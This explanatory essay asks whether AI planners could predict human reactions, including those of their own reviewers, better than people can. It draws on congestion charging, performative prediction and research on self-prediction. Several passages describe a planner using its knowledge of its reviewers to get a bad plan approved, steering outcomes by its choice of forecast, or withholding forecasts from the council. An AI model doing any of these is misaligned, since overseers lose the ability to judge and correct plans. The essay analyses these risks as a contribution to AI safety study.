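# AI planners that predict human reactions better than people can, including the reactions of their own reviewers

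## Plans whose results depend on how people react

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes a plan and forecasts its results. The reviewer is the person or body that approves, rejects or amends the plan: a city council, say, or a company board. Some of the forecasts behind a plan concern physical things, such as the load that a bridge will bear. Others concern people. A tax, a vaccination campaign or a new bus timetable works only if enough people respond to it roughly as its designers expected, and they may respond to the announcement as well as to the measure. A reflexive domain is an area of this kind, where outcomes depend on how people react to a plan or to forecasts about it. The weather is not one, since a forecast of rain leaves the rain as it was, whereas a forecast of traffic jams can send drivers elsewhere. (Forecasters in a reflexive domain sometimes look for a self-consistent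 forecast, one that comes true once people have heard it and reacted.)

A planner and its reviewer may not predict such reactions equally well. The foresight gap is the difference in their forecasting accuracy on the same question. When the gap is wide, a reviewer can read the whole plan and still not know what will happen if they approve it, while the planner can predict this fairly well.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, bases a proposal for using very capable AI safely on this division of roles. In his open agency model, generative models write many different plans on request, varied critics help to compare them, and separate agents with bounded tasks carry out the chosen plan in small steps that people can revise. Most of the plans are discarded. In his follow-up, *Role Architectures*, he writes that "choice is a human function" and that AI systems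 supply evaluations and explanations. Drexler considers it safer for plans to be readable descriptions than the hidden intentions of a single agent. He notes that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so an arbitrarily capable system could be writing the plans. Such a system may foresee effects of a plan that people miss when they read it.

### The argument from chaos

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, accepts that AI systems may far exceed people at processing information. It argues that this advantage shrinks as the horizon of a decision grows, so that even a very capable planner must have only a small advantage on long-range plans. Forecasting error rises with the horizon until it levels off at the error of some simple rule of thumb, such as the historical average. Beyond that point, a sophisticated forecaster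 does no better than a crude one. Weather forecasting behaves like this, and macroeconomic forecasting seems to. Barak and Edelman expect the same of corporate strategy and politics, which involve long periods and large numbers of people "who are themselves often difficult to predict".

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that prediction has a limit. In a chaotic system a small initial error δ₀ grows exponentially, as δ₀e^(λt), where λ measures how fast nearby starting points drift apart. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at time T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, even large improvements in measurement extend the forecast only modestly. If errors doubled every day, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would add about 3.3 days of useful forecast, and measuring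 it a thousand times more accurately would add about ten. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would also make people harder to manipulate. They concede that the questions about the brain as a whole are partly unsolved.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reached a similar view without chaos theory. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interest. They argued that people already perform close to the irreducible error in both tasks. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes predictions the essay makes about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified".

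Even if there is a limit to how accurate any forecaster can be, the foresight gap also depends on how far the reviewer falls short of that limit. The gap is E_R − E_P, where E_R and E_P are the reviewer's and planner's errors on some question. It can never exceed E_R − E_0, where E_0 is the error that no forecaster can remove. For the weather a month ahead, both fall back on the seasonal average, so E_R is already close to E_0 and the planner can gain almost no advantage. Trained teams of forecasters may be close to E_0 on elections too, but a city councillor with a briefing paper probably is not.

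Human reactions could therefore be an exception. Mass behaviour is partly regular, and people know themselves so poorly that a reviewer who relies on intuition or on asking around will make large errors. Heninger and Johnson allow for such regularity. They write that in relatively simple chaotic systems, forecasters can predict the statistics of the motion even where they cannot predict its path, although in messier systems the statistics also drift unpredictably. The number of drivers who will take the train in a month is easier to predict than the day on which a given driver will, and a plan usually needs only the number. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise grants that chaos sets limits but denies that they would keep a superintelligence from outsmarting people.

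A planner need not change anybody's mind if it can search through many plans for one that people will take well. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about social manipulation in particular. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little superior intelligence helps. That is a fair point about persuasion, but it does not carry over to prediction, because the parent who cannot get the toy can still forecast the refusal with near certainty.

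### A road charge

Suppose a city asks an AI planner how to relieve congestion, and the planner proposes charging cars that enter the centre during the day. The council reviews the plan. The result depends on drivers, who may pay the charge, switch to public transport or cancel the trip. It also depends on shopkeepers, who may lose or gain customers, and on voters, who may vote out the council and end the charge.

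The council can check much of the plan from documents, including the map of the cordon, the price at each hour, the exemptions, the legal power to levy the charge, the contractor's bill for cameras and the present traffic counts. Other entries look as if they can be checked the same way, but they depend on how drivers react. New York has charged vehicles entering Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 2025, and state law requires the scheme to earn enough net revenue to support $15 billion of transport projects, according to CiTTi Magazine's *New York congestion pricing cuts Manhattan traffic by 11% in first year*. Whether it does so depends on drivers, since those whom the charge keeps away pay nothing. From January to October the tolls brought in $573.1 million and operations cost $105.3 million, leaving $467.8 million. A reviewer could have checked the operating costs against contracts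 in advance, but estimating the toll revenue meant forecasting how drivers would respond to the price. Halfway through the year, the forecast for the full year was $500 million, according to CBS News' *Congestion pricing reducing traffic in NYC, increasing revenue after first 6 months*. The operator's figure for the full year was over $550 million.

Stockholm has the fuller record. It introduced a charge as a trial in January 2006, held a referendum that September and made the charge permanent in 2007. The planners there used a standard transport model. Such a model assigns each traveller a fairly simple utility function over travel time and cost, takes its parameters from how people already travel, and then computes what happens when one route becomes dearer. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, set the model's forecasts, and what car owners said about themselves,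 against what happened:

| Quantity | Source of the estimate | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic across the cordon, peak hours | Transport model | −17% | −19% |
| Traffic across the cordon, all charged hours | Transport model | −16% | −20% |
| Public transport passengers | Transport model | +6% | +4 to 5% |
| Private car trips across the cordon | Car owners' own answers | −5 to −10% | about −30% |

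The outcome in the last row is larger because commercial traffic fell much less than private traffic. In autumn 2004, 23% of car owners said they would drive across the cordon less often, and a year later 16% said so. In spring 2006, with the charge in force, 24% said they were doing so. Eliasson infers that travellers did not notice about three quarters of the reduction. Converting answers such as "somewhat less" into trips is imprecise, and some of the unreported reduction may come from people who changed jobs and never began a new car commute, so they had no change to report. Even so, these two problems cannot easily account for a discrepancy of three to one or more.

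*Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues, 2012) reports that the model also did considerably better than experts judging without one. Its one major failure was in forecasting the fall in queuing times, which its static representation of the road network could not reproduce. Travellers' choices were therefore easier to forecast than queues in this case. But one success does not show that such forecasts are generally accurate. *The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes* (2015) tested a model against observations from the same trial and found that it overestimated the effect on traffic volumes. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014) found that when Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, drivers adapted in many of the same ways as in Stockholm, but the accuracy of the forecasts and the level of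 public support differed.

There is much less evidence about the effect on shopkeepers. *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, from New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), reports that sales tax receipts rose by over 6% in the first year. But the MTA runs the scheme and has good reason to praise it, and the rise doesn't show what shops would have taken without the charge. A council would struggle to establish this effect even afterwards, let alone in advance.

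A council relying on opinion polls would most likely have misjudged the voters. Excluding the undecided, support for Stockholm's congestion charge stood at 43% in 2004 and 34% in 2005, just before the trial. Four months into the trial it was 53%, and by 2011 it had reached 68%. Opponents had proposed the referendum because they were confident of winning it. Commentators mostly attribute the rise in support to the benefits people saw, but Eliasson finds that beliefs about the benefits changed only a little while support rose in every group. Among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%. He suggests that people came to associate the charge with different existing attitudes, but admits that no single explanation is conclusive. He also cites a 2003 Norwegian study that had already found that opinion became more favourable once charges were in place. A planner with access to that research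 might have forecast a majority when polls showed only about a third in favour.

A plan can depend on such a forecast without stating it. In Stockholm the authorities decided to hold the referendum after the trial rather than before it, a choice Eliasson judged crucial. In a planner's draft, the date would be one line of a timetable, and a councillor could confirm that it was lawful and convenient without noticing that the scheme's survival depended on it. The choice of a name for the measure can also rest on an unstated forecast, because "road toll" and "environmental charge" evoke different attitudes in voters.

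### The public and the reviewer

People who worry about planners with superior foresight often conflate the claim that the planner predicts the affected public better than the reviewer does with the claim that it predicts the reviewer. In the road-charge case, the first claim is about how many drivers will stay away and how the city will vote. The second is about whether this council will approve this draft, with this map and this front-page summary.

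A planner can be better than people at predicting the public but not its reviewers, or the reverse. Stockholm's transport model forecast drivers' behaviour well and contained nothing about councillors. A system trained on years of council minutes could be excellent at predicting which proposals pass, yet unable to predict what drivers do. Predicting the public better can improve a road charge, provided the planner reports its forecasts honestly. Knowledge of the reviewers doesn't improve the charge itself, though it can help the planner explain a plan clearly or get a bad one approved.

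A planner can become able to predict its reviewers' reactions without anyone designing it to. *Role Architectures* mentions that language models can supply predictive models of human preferences, which Drexler intends as guidance for AI agents and for those who evaluate plans. He also observes that people keep and spread systems whose results appeal to them, which favours appealing behaviour even if no system intends it. If so, a council that keeps using whichever planner's drafts it likes best is selecting over time for planners that suit its taste.

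The people affected by a plan can also be its reviewers. Stockholm's voters experienced the trial from January 2006 and reviewed it that September.

### Three meanings of "better than humans"

A claim that an AI system predicts people "better than humans" may refer to any of three comparisons. The system may predict a person more accurately than other people do. It may be more accurate than self-prediction, the person's own forecast of what they will later do, choose or feel. Or it may match the person's answers on a questionnaire as closely as the person does when retaking it later, a measure known as retest consistency.

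A model can predict people's behavior better than their colleagues do but worse than the people themselves do, or the other way around. Suppose a model predicts whether each of a hundred drivers will stop commuting by car once the charge starts, and it is right about 70 of them. If the drivers' colleagues are right about 60 and the drivers themselves about 75, the model is more accurate than the colleagues but less accurate than the drivers. If the colleagues are right about 75 and the drivers, who underestimate their own flexibility, are right about 55, the reverse is true.

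Retest consistency is an even less direct measure, because it concerns what people say, not what they do. Stockholm's three surveys produced reasonably consistent answers across the population, but those answers were consistently wrong about traffic. A model that perfectly reproduced each car owner's answers would have implied a 5 to 10% fall in trips and been as wrong about the actual fall as the car owners were. The transport model predicted traffic well but could not have predicted anyone's survey answers.

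The Stockholm model beat both expert judgement and the travellers' own answers, but only on totals. Errors about individual drivers cancel out when there are hundreds of thousands of them, so a model can get the sum right even if it can't predict which drivers will leave the car at home. A total is enough for a council that wants a revenue estimate, but a planner trying to foresee the vote of a committee of nine would need to predict individual members, because misjudging one can reverse the result.

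## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a city announces that its new road charge will cut traffic by a fifth. Some drivers who had meant to take the train may drive instead because they expect clear roads, so traffic falls by less than a fifth. The planner had forecast how drivers would respond to the charge, but they also responded to the forecast. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a published forecast of this kind can come true.

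### Morgenstern, Merton and the replies of 1954

When Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, wrote his 1928 thesis, many economists hoped to predict the course of the economy with new statistical methods. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated the forecast. For example, if a trusted institute forecasts a high price for wheat next autumn, farmers sow more wheat and the price falls. Morgenstern believed that this problem affected predictions about society in general but not predictions about nature.

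His argument shows that a forecast can change the outcome, but this is less than he wanted to prove, because the change may bring the outcome closer to the forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), imagined a solvent bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief about a situation leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. Merton mentioned the opposite case, which he called the suicidal prophecy, only in a footnote.

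Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that these workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion closed many jobs to them, and thousands took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike. As evidence that the belief had helped produce the behaviour, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. He called the result a "reign of error", because whoever made the prophecy can cite events as proof.

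Neither Morgenstern nor Merton settled whether a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a forecast and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded in 1954 that this is possible in principle, as did Herbert Simon in another paper that year. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, covers price forecasts. Simon's paper covers election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect).

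Their argument is short. Let p be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1 such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(p) be the share that results once voters have heard it. R is the reaction function, the rule that gives people's response to each published forecast or plan. A self-consistent forecast p* is a fixed point of this function:

R(p*) = p*

The difference R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, because R(p) is a share and must lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the response jump, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. A forecast of that p comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

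The proof shows that such a forecast exists but not how to find it, and its assumption of continuity often fails. In some American school districts, counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, so a pupil's real prospects jump as the prediction crosses the threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

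### Traffic and bank withdrawals

Suppose that 80% of a town's commuters take the main road on an ordinary morning. A navigation service starts to publish a forecast p of that share, and each percentage point in the forecast sends half a percentage point of commuters elsewhere:

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

A forecast of 0.8 would be correct if nobody heard it. Once the service publishes it, the share falls to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The self-consistent forecast satisfies p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.8 and p* ≈ 0.53. If the service publishes 53%, then 53% of commuters take the main road. The forecast is accurate, and publishing it has also cut traffic on that road by a third from its usual level.

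A service that doesn't know the reaction function might publish each day's result as the next day's forecast. Its forecasts would run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, because the error changes sign and halves each day. They converge only because the drivers' reaction is fairly mild. With R(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be self-consistent.

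The bank behaves differently. Let p be the share of depositors who, according to a newspaper, will withdraw their money on Friday, and let the reaction function be

R(p) = 3p² − 2p³

This is an S-shaped curve. Fewer depositors withdraw than forecast when they hear that only a few will, and more do when they hear that most will. Setting R(p) = p and factorising gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the self-consistent forecasts are 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast, polls depositors the next day about their plans for Friday, and prints the result as its new forecast. The table shows the successive forecasts from two starting points, with the traffic forecasts for comparison.

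| Round | Traffic, from 0.8 | Bank, from 0.4 | Bank, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 6 | 0.525 | 0.028 | 0.972 |

Forecasts that start at 0.4 drift towards 0 and the bank survives, while forecasts that start at 0.6 drift towards 1 and it fails. A forecast of exactly 0.5 would come true, but the slope of R there is 1.5, so any small error grows by about half with each poll.

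### Accuracy does not show neutrality

A newspaper that knew how the bank's depositors would react to each forecast could print either that nobody will withdraw or that everybody will, and whichever it printed would come true. When several forecasts are self-consistent in this way, a forecaster who insists on being right still has to pick one, and that choice decides what happens to the bank. An auditor who later compared the forecast with the outcome would find nothing wrong.

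Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suggests calling self-fulfilling beliefs arbitrary rather than false, because a different belief would have created a different reality. His definition also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so their expectation is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. A bank run does meet the definition, because depositors believe they have detected a weak bank.

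Some banks really are insolvent, so a correct forecast of failure does not show whether the forecast caused the failure. To find out, someone has to change the belief and see whether the outcome changes. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers picked pupils at random, told the teacher that these pupils had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year. He notes that such experiments probably give a lower bound on the effect of belief, since people who suspect a trick do not fully believe what the researchers tell them. A city can rarely run such a test, because it introduces a road charge once and publishes one forecast about it.

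Accuracy can also mislead when there is no choice among self-consistent forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. If staff respond to a warning with follow-up care and the patient stays well, the prediction turns out wrong. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors who trust it may withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the predicted death. Scoring these models only on whether their predictions came true would penalize the useful warning and reward the harmful prediction.

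### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers took up the problem late. Their standard methods assume that a model's predictions don't change the source of the data. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues dropped this assumption and named the resulting field performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they are about. In a common example, a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Similarly, when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely.

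The central device is the distribution map D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results once people are living with that model. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss, or penalty for error, of model θ on data from D. A firm that notices its model getting worse usually retrains it on recent data. In symbols, it starts with a model θ₀ and repeatedly computes

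θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

Each new model fits the data its predecessor produced, and then changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already has the lowest risk on the data it produces. Such a model is the machine-learning counterpart of a self-consistent forecast.

The 2020 paper gave a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable model. It involves three quantities:

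- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. (The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.)
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, measures how steeply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
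- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters can change when a data point changes.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1 and the distance shrinks towards zero. If any of the three assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

The traffic example is a simple case of the theorem. Let the model be a single number θ, the published share, and let the loss be ½(y − θ)², where y is the share that turns up. Then γ = β = 1, and ε is the steepest slope of the reaction function, ignoring its sign. For traffic this is 0.5, so the error shrinks by at least half in each round, and in the table it halves exactly. For the bank it is 1.5, and the condition fails. The bank has three stable points, and retraining moves away from the one at 0.5 unless it starts there exactly.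 ("Stable" here means only that a model is best on its own data, not that nearby models drift towards it.)

A stable model need not be a good one. A performatively optimal model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce this loss. Learning fits the model to the data as they are, while steering moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Retraining only searches for a better fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a firm collects there never contradict its model, even if another model would do much better.

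Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why optimal models are usually harder to find than stable ones. A firm can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but to check that it is optimal, the firm has to know how people would respond to every alternative. The survey adds that a developer who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can run all these rounds inside the simulation. A navigation service that learns by trial and error sends real drivers into jams before it settles near 0.53, whereas an AI planner with a good estimate of the reaction function can work out the answer first and publish once.

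Such an estimate is hard to get from records. Suppose a service always forecasts heavy traffic on rainy Fridays and light traffic otherwise. If the main road is quiet on rainy Fridays, nobody can tell from the records whether the rain or the forecast kept drivers away. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that when a deterministic model produced the predictions, data on people's features, the predictions and the outcomes do not in general reveal the effect of the predictions. They also show that the effect can be recovered if the predictions included some randomness, or if they took only a few discrete values while the underlying relationship was smooth. In every case, somebody must have recorded the predictions at the time. A planner that has read every past traffic count but none of the forecasts drivers heard would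 therefore struggle to learn how drivers respond to forecasts.

### Calibrated forecasts that are no use

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently find approximately calibrated forecasts however people respond to them. The proof assumes that the forecasts can affect the outcomes but not the features they are based on, such as a pupil's past grades, and that the outcomes lie within fixed bounds. The result holds even if the forecaster doesn't know how people will respond and a slight change in a forecast can make outcomes jump.

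The proof uses forecasting algorithms designed for a game in which the forecaster commits to a forecast each round and an opponent who has seen it then chooses the outcome. Some of these algorithms keep their average calibration error small against any opponent, so the error also stays small when the public merely reacts to the forecast. Perdomo runs such an algorithm for n rounds on real people, which produces n forecasting rules, and then picks one at random for each new forecast. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as for ordinary estimation from a sample.

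This goes well beyond the 1954 results, which proved that a suitable forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one. Perdomo then shows that the forecasts can be almost worthless. In his example, the probability of an event after a forecast p is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is self-consistent, since the probability always differs from it by 0.01. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is nevertheless calibrated to within any tolerance. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always publishing 0, or always publishing 1, would give an error of only 0.01.

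The comparison also shows that accuracy alone may not determine which forecast to publish. If the event is a pupil's graduation, publishing a forecast of 0 makes failure almost certain and publishing 1 makes success almost certain, yet both forecasts have the same error. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the pupil's success, so someone has to add that preference by judging what should happen.

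### Performative power

How much a forecaster can steer people depends on how many of them listen. Morgenstern already distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. In 2022 Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of this influence, which they call performative power. For each change in a given set that a firm could make to its algorithm, they average how much each user's behaviour would differ with and without the change. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. A firm with no performative power can only adapt its predictions to people's behaviour, much as a small seller has to accept the market price.

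Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the measure with Google's power over a price-comparison site. In an online experiment, consistently ranking a top search result lower changed its traffic by as much as 66%. They suppose that Google supplies 80% of the site's search referrals, that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect over those two positions is 0.8 × 66%. Google could then influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30% of the site's traffic. Because the shares are assumptions, the figure mainly illustrates the method.

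Competition can reduce performative power. In a simple model where two firms offer perfectly substitutable services, neither firm has any. Forecasts about a city's road charge rarely face such competition. If the council adopts the planner's forecast as its official one and newspapers repeat it, most residents will hear no other, so the planner can have considerable performative power even though it has no authority to make decisions.

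### Private forecasts and people who defy them

All these difficulties arise because people hear the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no influence on events. In the traffic example, the private forecast of 0.8 is correct as long as the service doesn't publish it, but a published forecast must be a fixed point to be correct.

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in the mid-1960s that some behaviour would remain unpredictable even so. Suppose a woman must choose one of two boxes and wants to prove the forecaster wrong. If she hears that she will take one box, she takes the other, so neither forecast is self-consistent. The 1954 proof doesn't apply because there is nothing between left and right. Scriven added that keeping the forecast secret may not help. If she has the same information about herself and the same laws of behaviour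 as the forecaster, she can work out the forecast and do the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument assumes both the forecaster and the person can have enough time to finish their calculations in the same contest. To predict her choice, the forecaster has to work through her calculations, while she has to work through the forecaster's to reproduce the prediction. The more one of them calculates, the more time the other needs. Perhaps for every such person there could be a forecaster with enough time, and for every forecaster a person with enough time, but it does not follow that both could have enough time when matched against each other.

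Lewis and Richardson's reply doesn't address forecasts that are announced to the person they are about. A person who is told what she will do can still do something else, however much computing power the forecaster has. The forecaster could state a probability instead, and Perdomo's theorem implies that it could stay calibrated even if she tries to prove it wrong. But suppose she takes the left box whenever the stated chance of "left" is 50% or less, and the right box otherwise. The calibrated forecasts would then stay around 50% indefinitely, which wouldn't help anyone predict her choice.

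When a forecast is private, whoever can calculate more has the advantage. A councillor who wants to defy an AI planner's forecast cannot do so deliberately if she neither hears it nor can reproduce it. She could limit the planner's accuracy to 50% by tossing a coin, but few people want to decide on a road charge by chance.

A planner that keeps its forecasts private therefore avoids the problem of self-consistency, because people respond only to its plan. The planner only needs to estimate the response to each draft, and it can do this for a hundred drafts and submit the one with the best predicted result. It doesn't need a fixed point, so the reaction function doesn't have to be continuous. The protection is imperfect, because plans can reveal forecasts. A city that builds a huge car park beside a suburban station shows that it expects many drivers to switch to the train.

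A planner that keeps its forecast private is still not neutral, because it influences what people do through its choice of draft. A council judging a road charge also needs to know how many drivers the planner expects to stay away, and a public body often cannot see such a figure without the public seeing it too. Withholding the forecast keeps the prediction simpler, because the planner doesn't have to allow for the public's reaction to it, but the council then has to approve the charge without knowing what the planner expects.

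## How well people foresee their own behaviour

A councillor who has to judge a road charge without seeing the planner's forecast will probably ask herself whether she would pay, take the train or stay at home. If she thinks of herself as a fairly typical driver, she may treat this self-prediction as a forecast for the whole city. Stockholm's car owners cut their trips far more than their own answers implied. This is one reason to doubt the common assumption, noted by Vazire and Mehl in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, that people know themselves better than anyone else knows them. Psychologists have tested self-prediction more directly by recording what people say they will do and then observing what they do.

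### Reasons that people give for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

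People also credit causes that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the missing lines only afterwards predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions by applying a general theory of what influences people, which outsiders share, rather than by observing their own thoughts. Their explanations are right whenever the theory happens to be right.

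Such theories can also mislead people when they predict behaviour. The psychologists Latané and Darley found in many experiments that a person is less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Nisbett and Wilson recount that when the two described the experiments to other people, these people uniformly predicted that the bystanders would make no difference to anyone's behaviour, including their own.

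Outsiders who have only a theory are no better at identifying what influenced people's behaviour than those people are. Nisbett and Wilson chose their experiments because they expected participants to be wrong about what had influenced them, but they admit that their own guesses were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They learned what had influenced the participants by comparing groups that had seen different things.

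Their conclusion is disputed. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review selective and incomplete, and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the researchers wanted to hear. Other critics reanalysed one of the experiments and found evidence that people did have access to their reasons. A person who is wrong about why she acts can also still be right about what she will do. A shopper may know that she will buy stockings today without knowing why she will choose the pair on the right. Reasons matter more when a reviewer amends a plan. A councillor who renames a charge or changes its hours because she thinks she knows what puts drivers off is relying on the kind of causal theory that failed in these experiments.

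### The planning fallacy

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Both averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students met their predicted date, and fewer than half met even the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could. The planning fallacy is people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects run late. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

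The estimates were still informative. Students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average error, counting both early and late finishes, was 22.6 days, and the average delay was 21.6 days, so almost all of the error was lateness. An outsider who knew that such students finish about three weeks later than they predict could correct the average by adding three weeks to each estimate, which would keep the students in the same order. More generally, self-predictions can be systematically biased without being entirely unrealistic (Armor, 2006).

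A reviewer can't remove this kind of error by asking more people. Errors that nearly all fall on the same side don't cancel out in a total the way the Stockholm model's errors did, so a survey of ten thousand students would still have been about three weeks early.

Buehler and colleagues looked for the source of this optimism by recording students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for doing the work, and only 1% concerned problems with earlier projects. In the next experiment, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Those who first recalled how they had done on similar assignments were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only among students who also worked out which finish date their past habits implied and described how they might come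 to finish then. These students predicted an average of 7.0 days and took an average of 7.0 days.

However, their individual predictions were no more accurate. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for students who had not done the exercise. Some had become too pessimistic, and their errors balanced those of the students who were still too optimistic.

Outsiders had no advantage here either. The researchers gave 123 observers information about the students and asked them to predict when each had finished the assignment. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, the students had predicted 5.5, and the actual average was 6.8. The observers' average error was 2.7 days and the students' was 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their forecast, which hardly any student had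 done. But the record was a poor guide, because students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline and finished this assignment much earlier. A base rate, the frequency of an outcome in past cases, improves a forecast only if those cases are similar to the new one.

### Generosity, romance and future feelings

People tend to expect better behaviour of themselves than of others, which psychologists call the holier-than-thou phenomenon. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning studied it in 2000 by comparing predicted with actual generosity. According to an article in *The Psychologist*, people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. They have a rough but valid understanding of human nature, which they fail to apply to themselves.

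People don't always overestimate how well they will behave. Teper and colleagues (2011) found that people underestimated how morally they would act, and traced the error to bodily signs of emotional arousal, which a real dilemma provokes but an imagined one may not. A reviewer who marks down every flattering self-prediction would therefore make some of them less accurate.

Romantic relationships are a better test of how well outsiders predict behaviour, because the couple have nearly all the private information. *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships* (MacDonald and Ross, 1999) reports two studies that followed relationships over time. University students, their roommates and their parents predicted how long the students' relationships would last. The students were the most optimistic and focused mainly on the strengths of the relationship. They were also the least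 accurate, according to a Newswise announcement of the researchers' 1997 talk. Parents did better, and roommates did best.

The students may have known how often such relationships fail. Macmillan Learning describes a survey in which 137 people applying for marriage licences correctly estimated that about half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance of divorce at zero. An outsider can do better by applying the general rate to every couple, but still won't know which couples will part. Gordon, Thorson and colleagues write in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that reasonably accurate predictions about specific couples are still challenging, even after decades of research on what makes relationships last.

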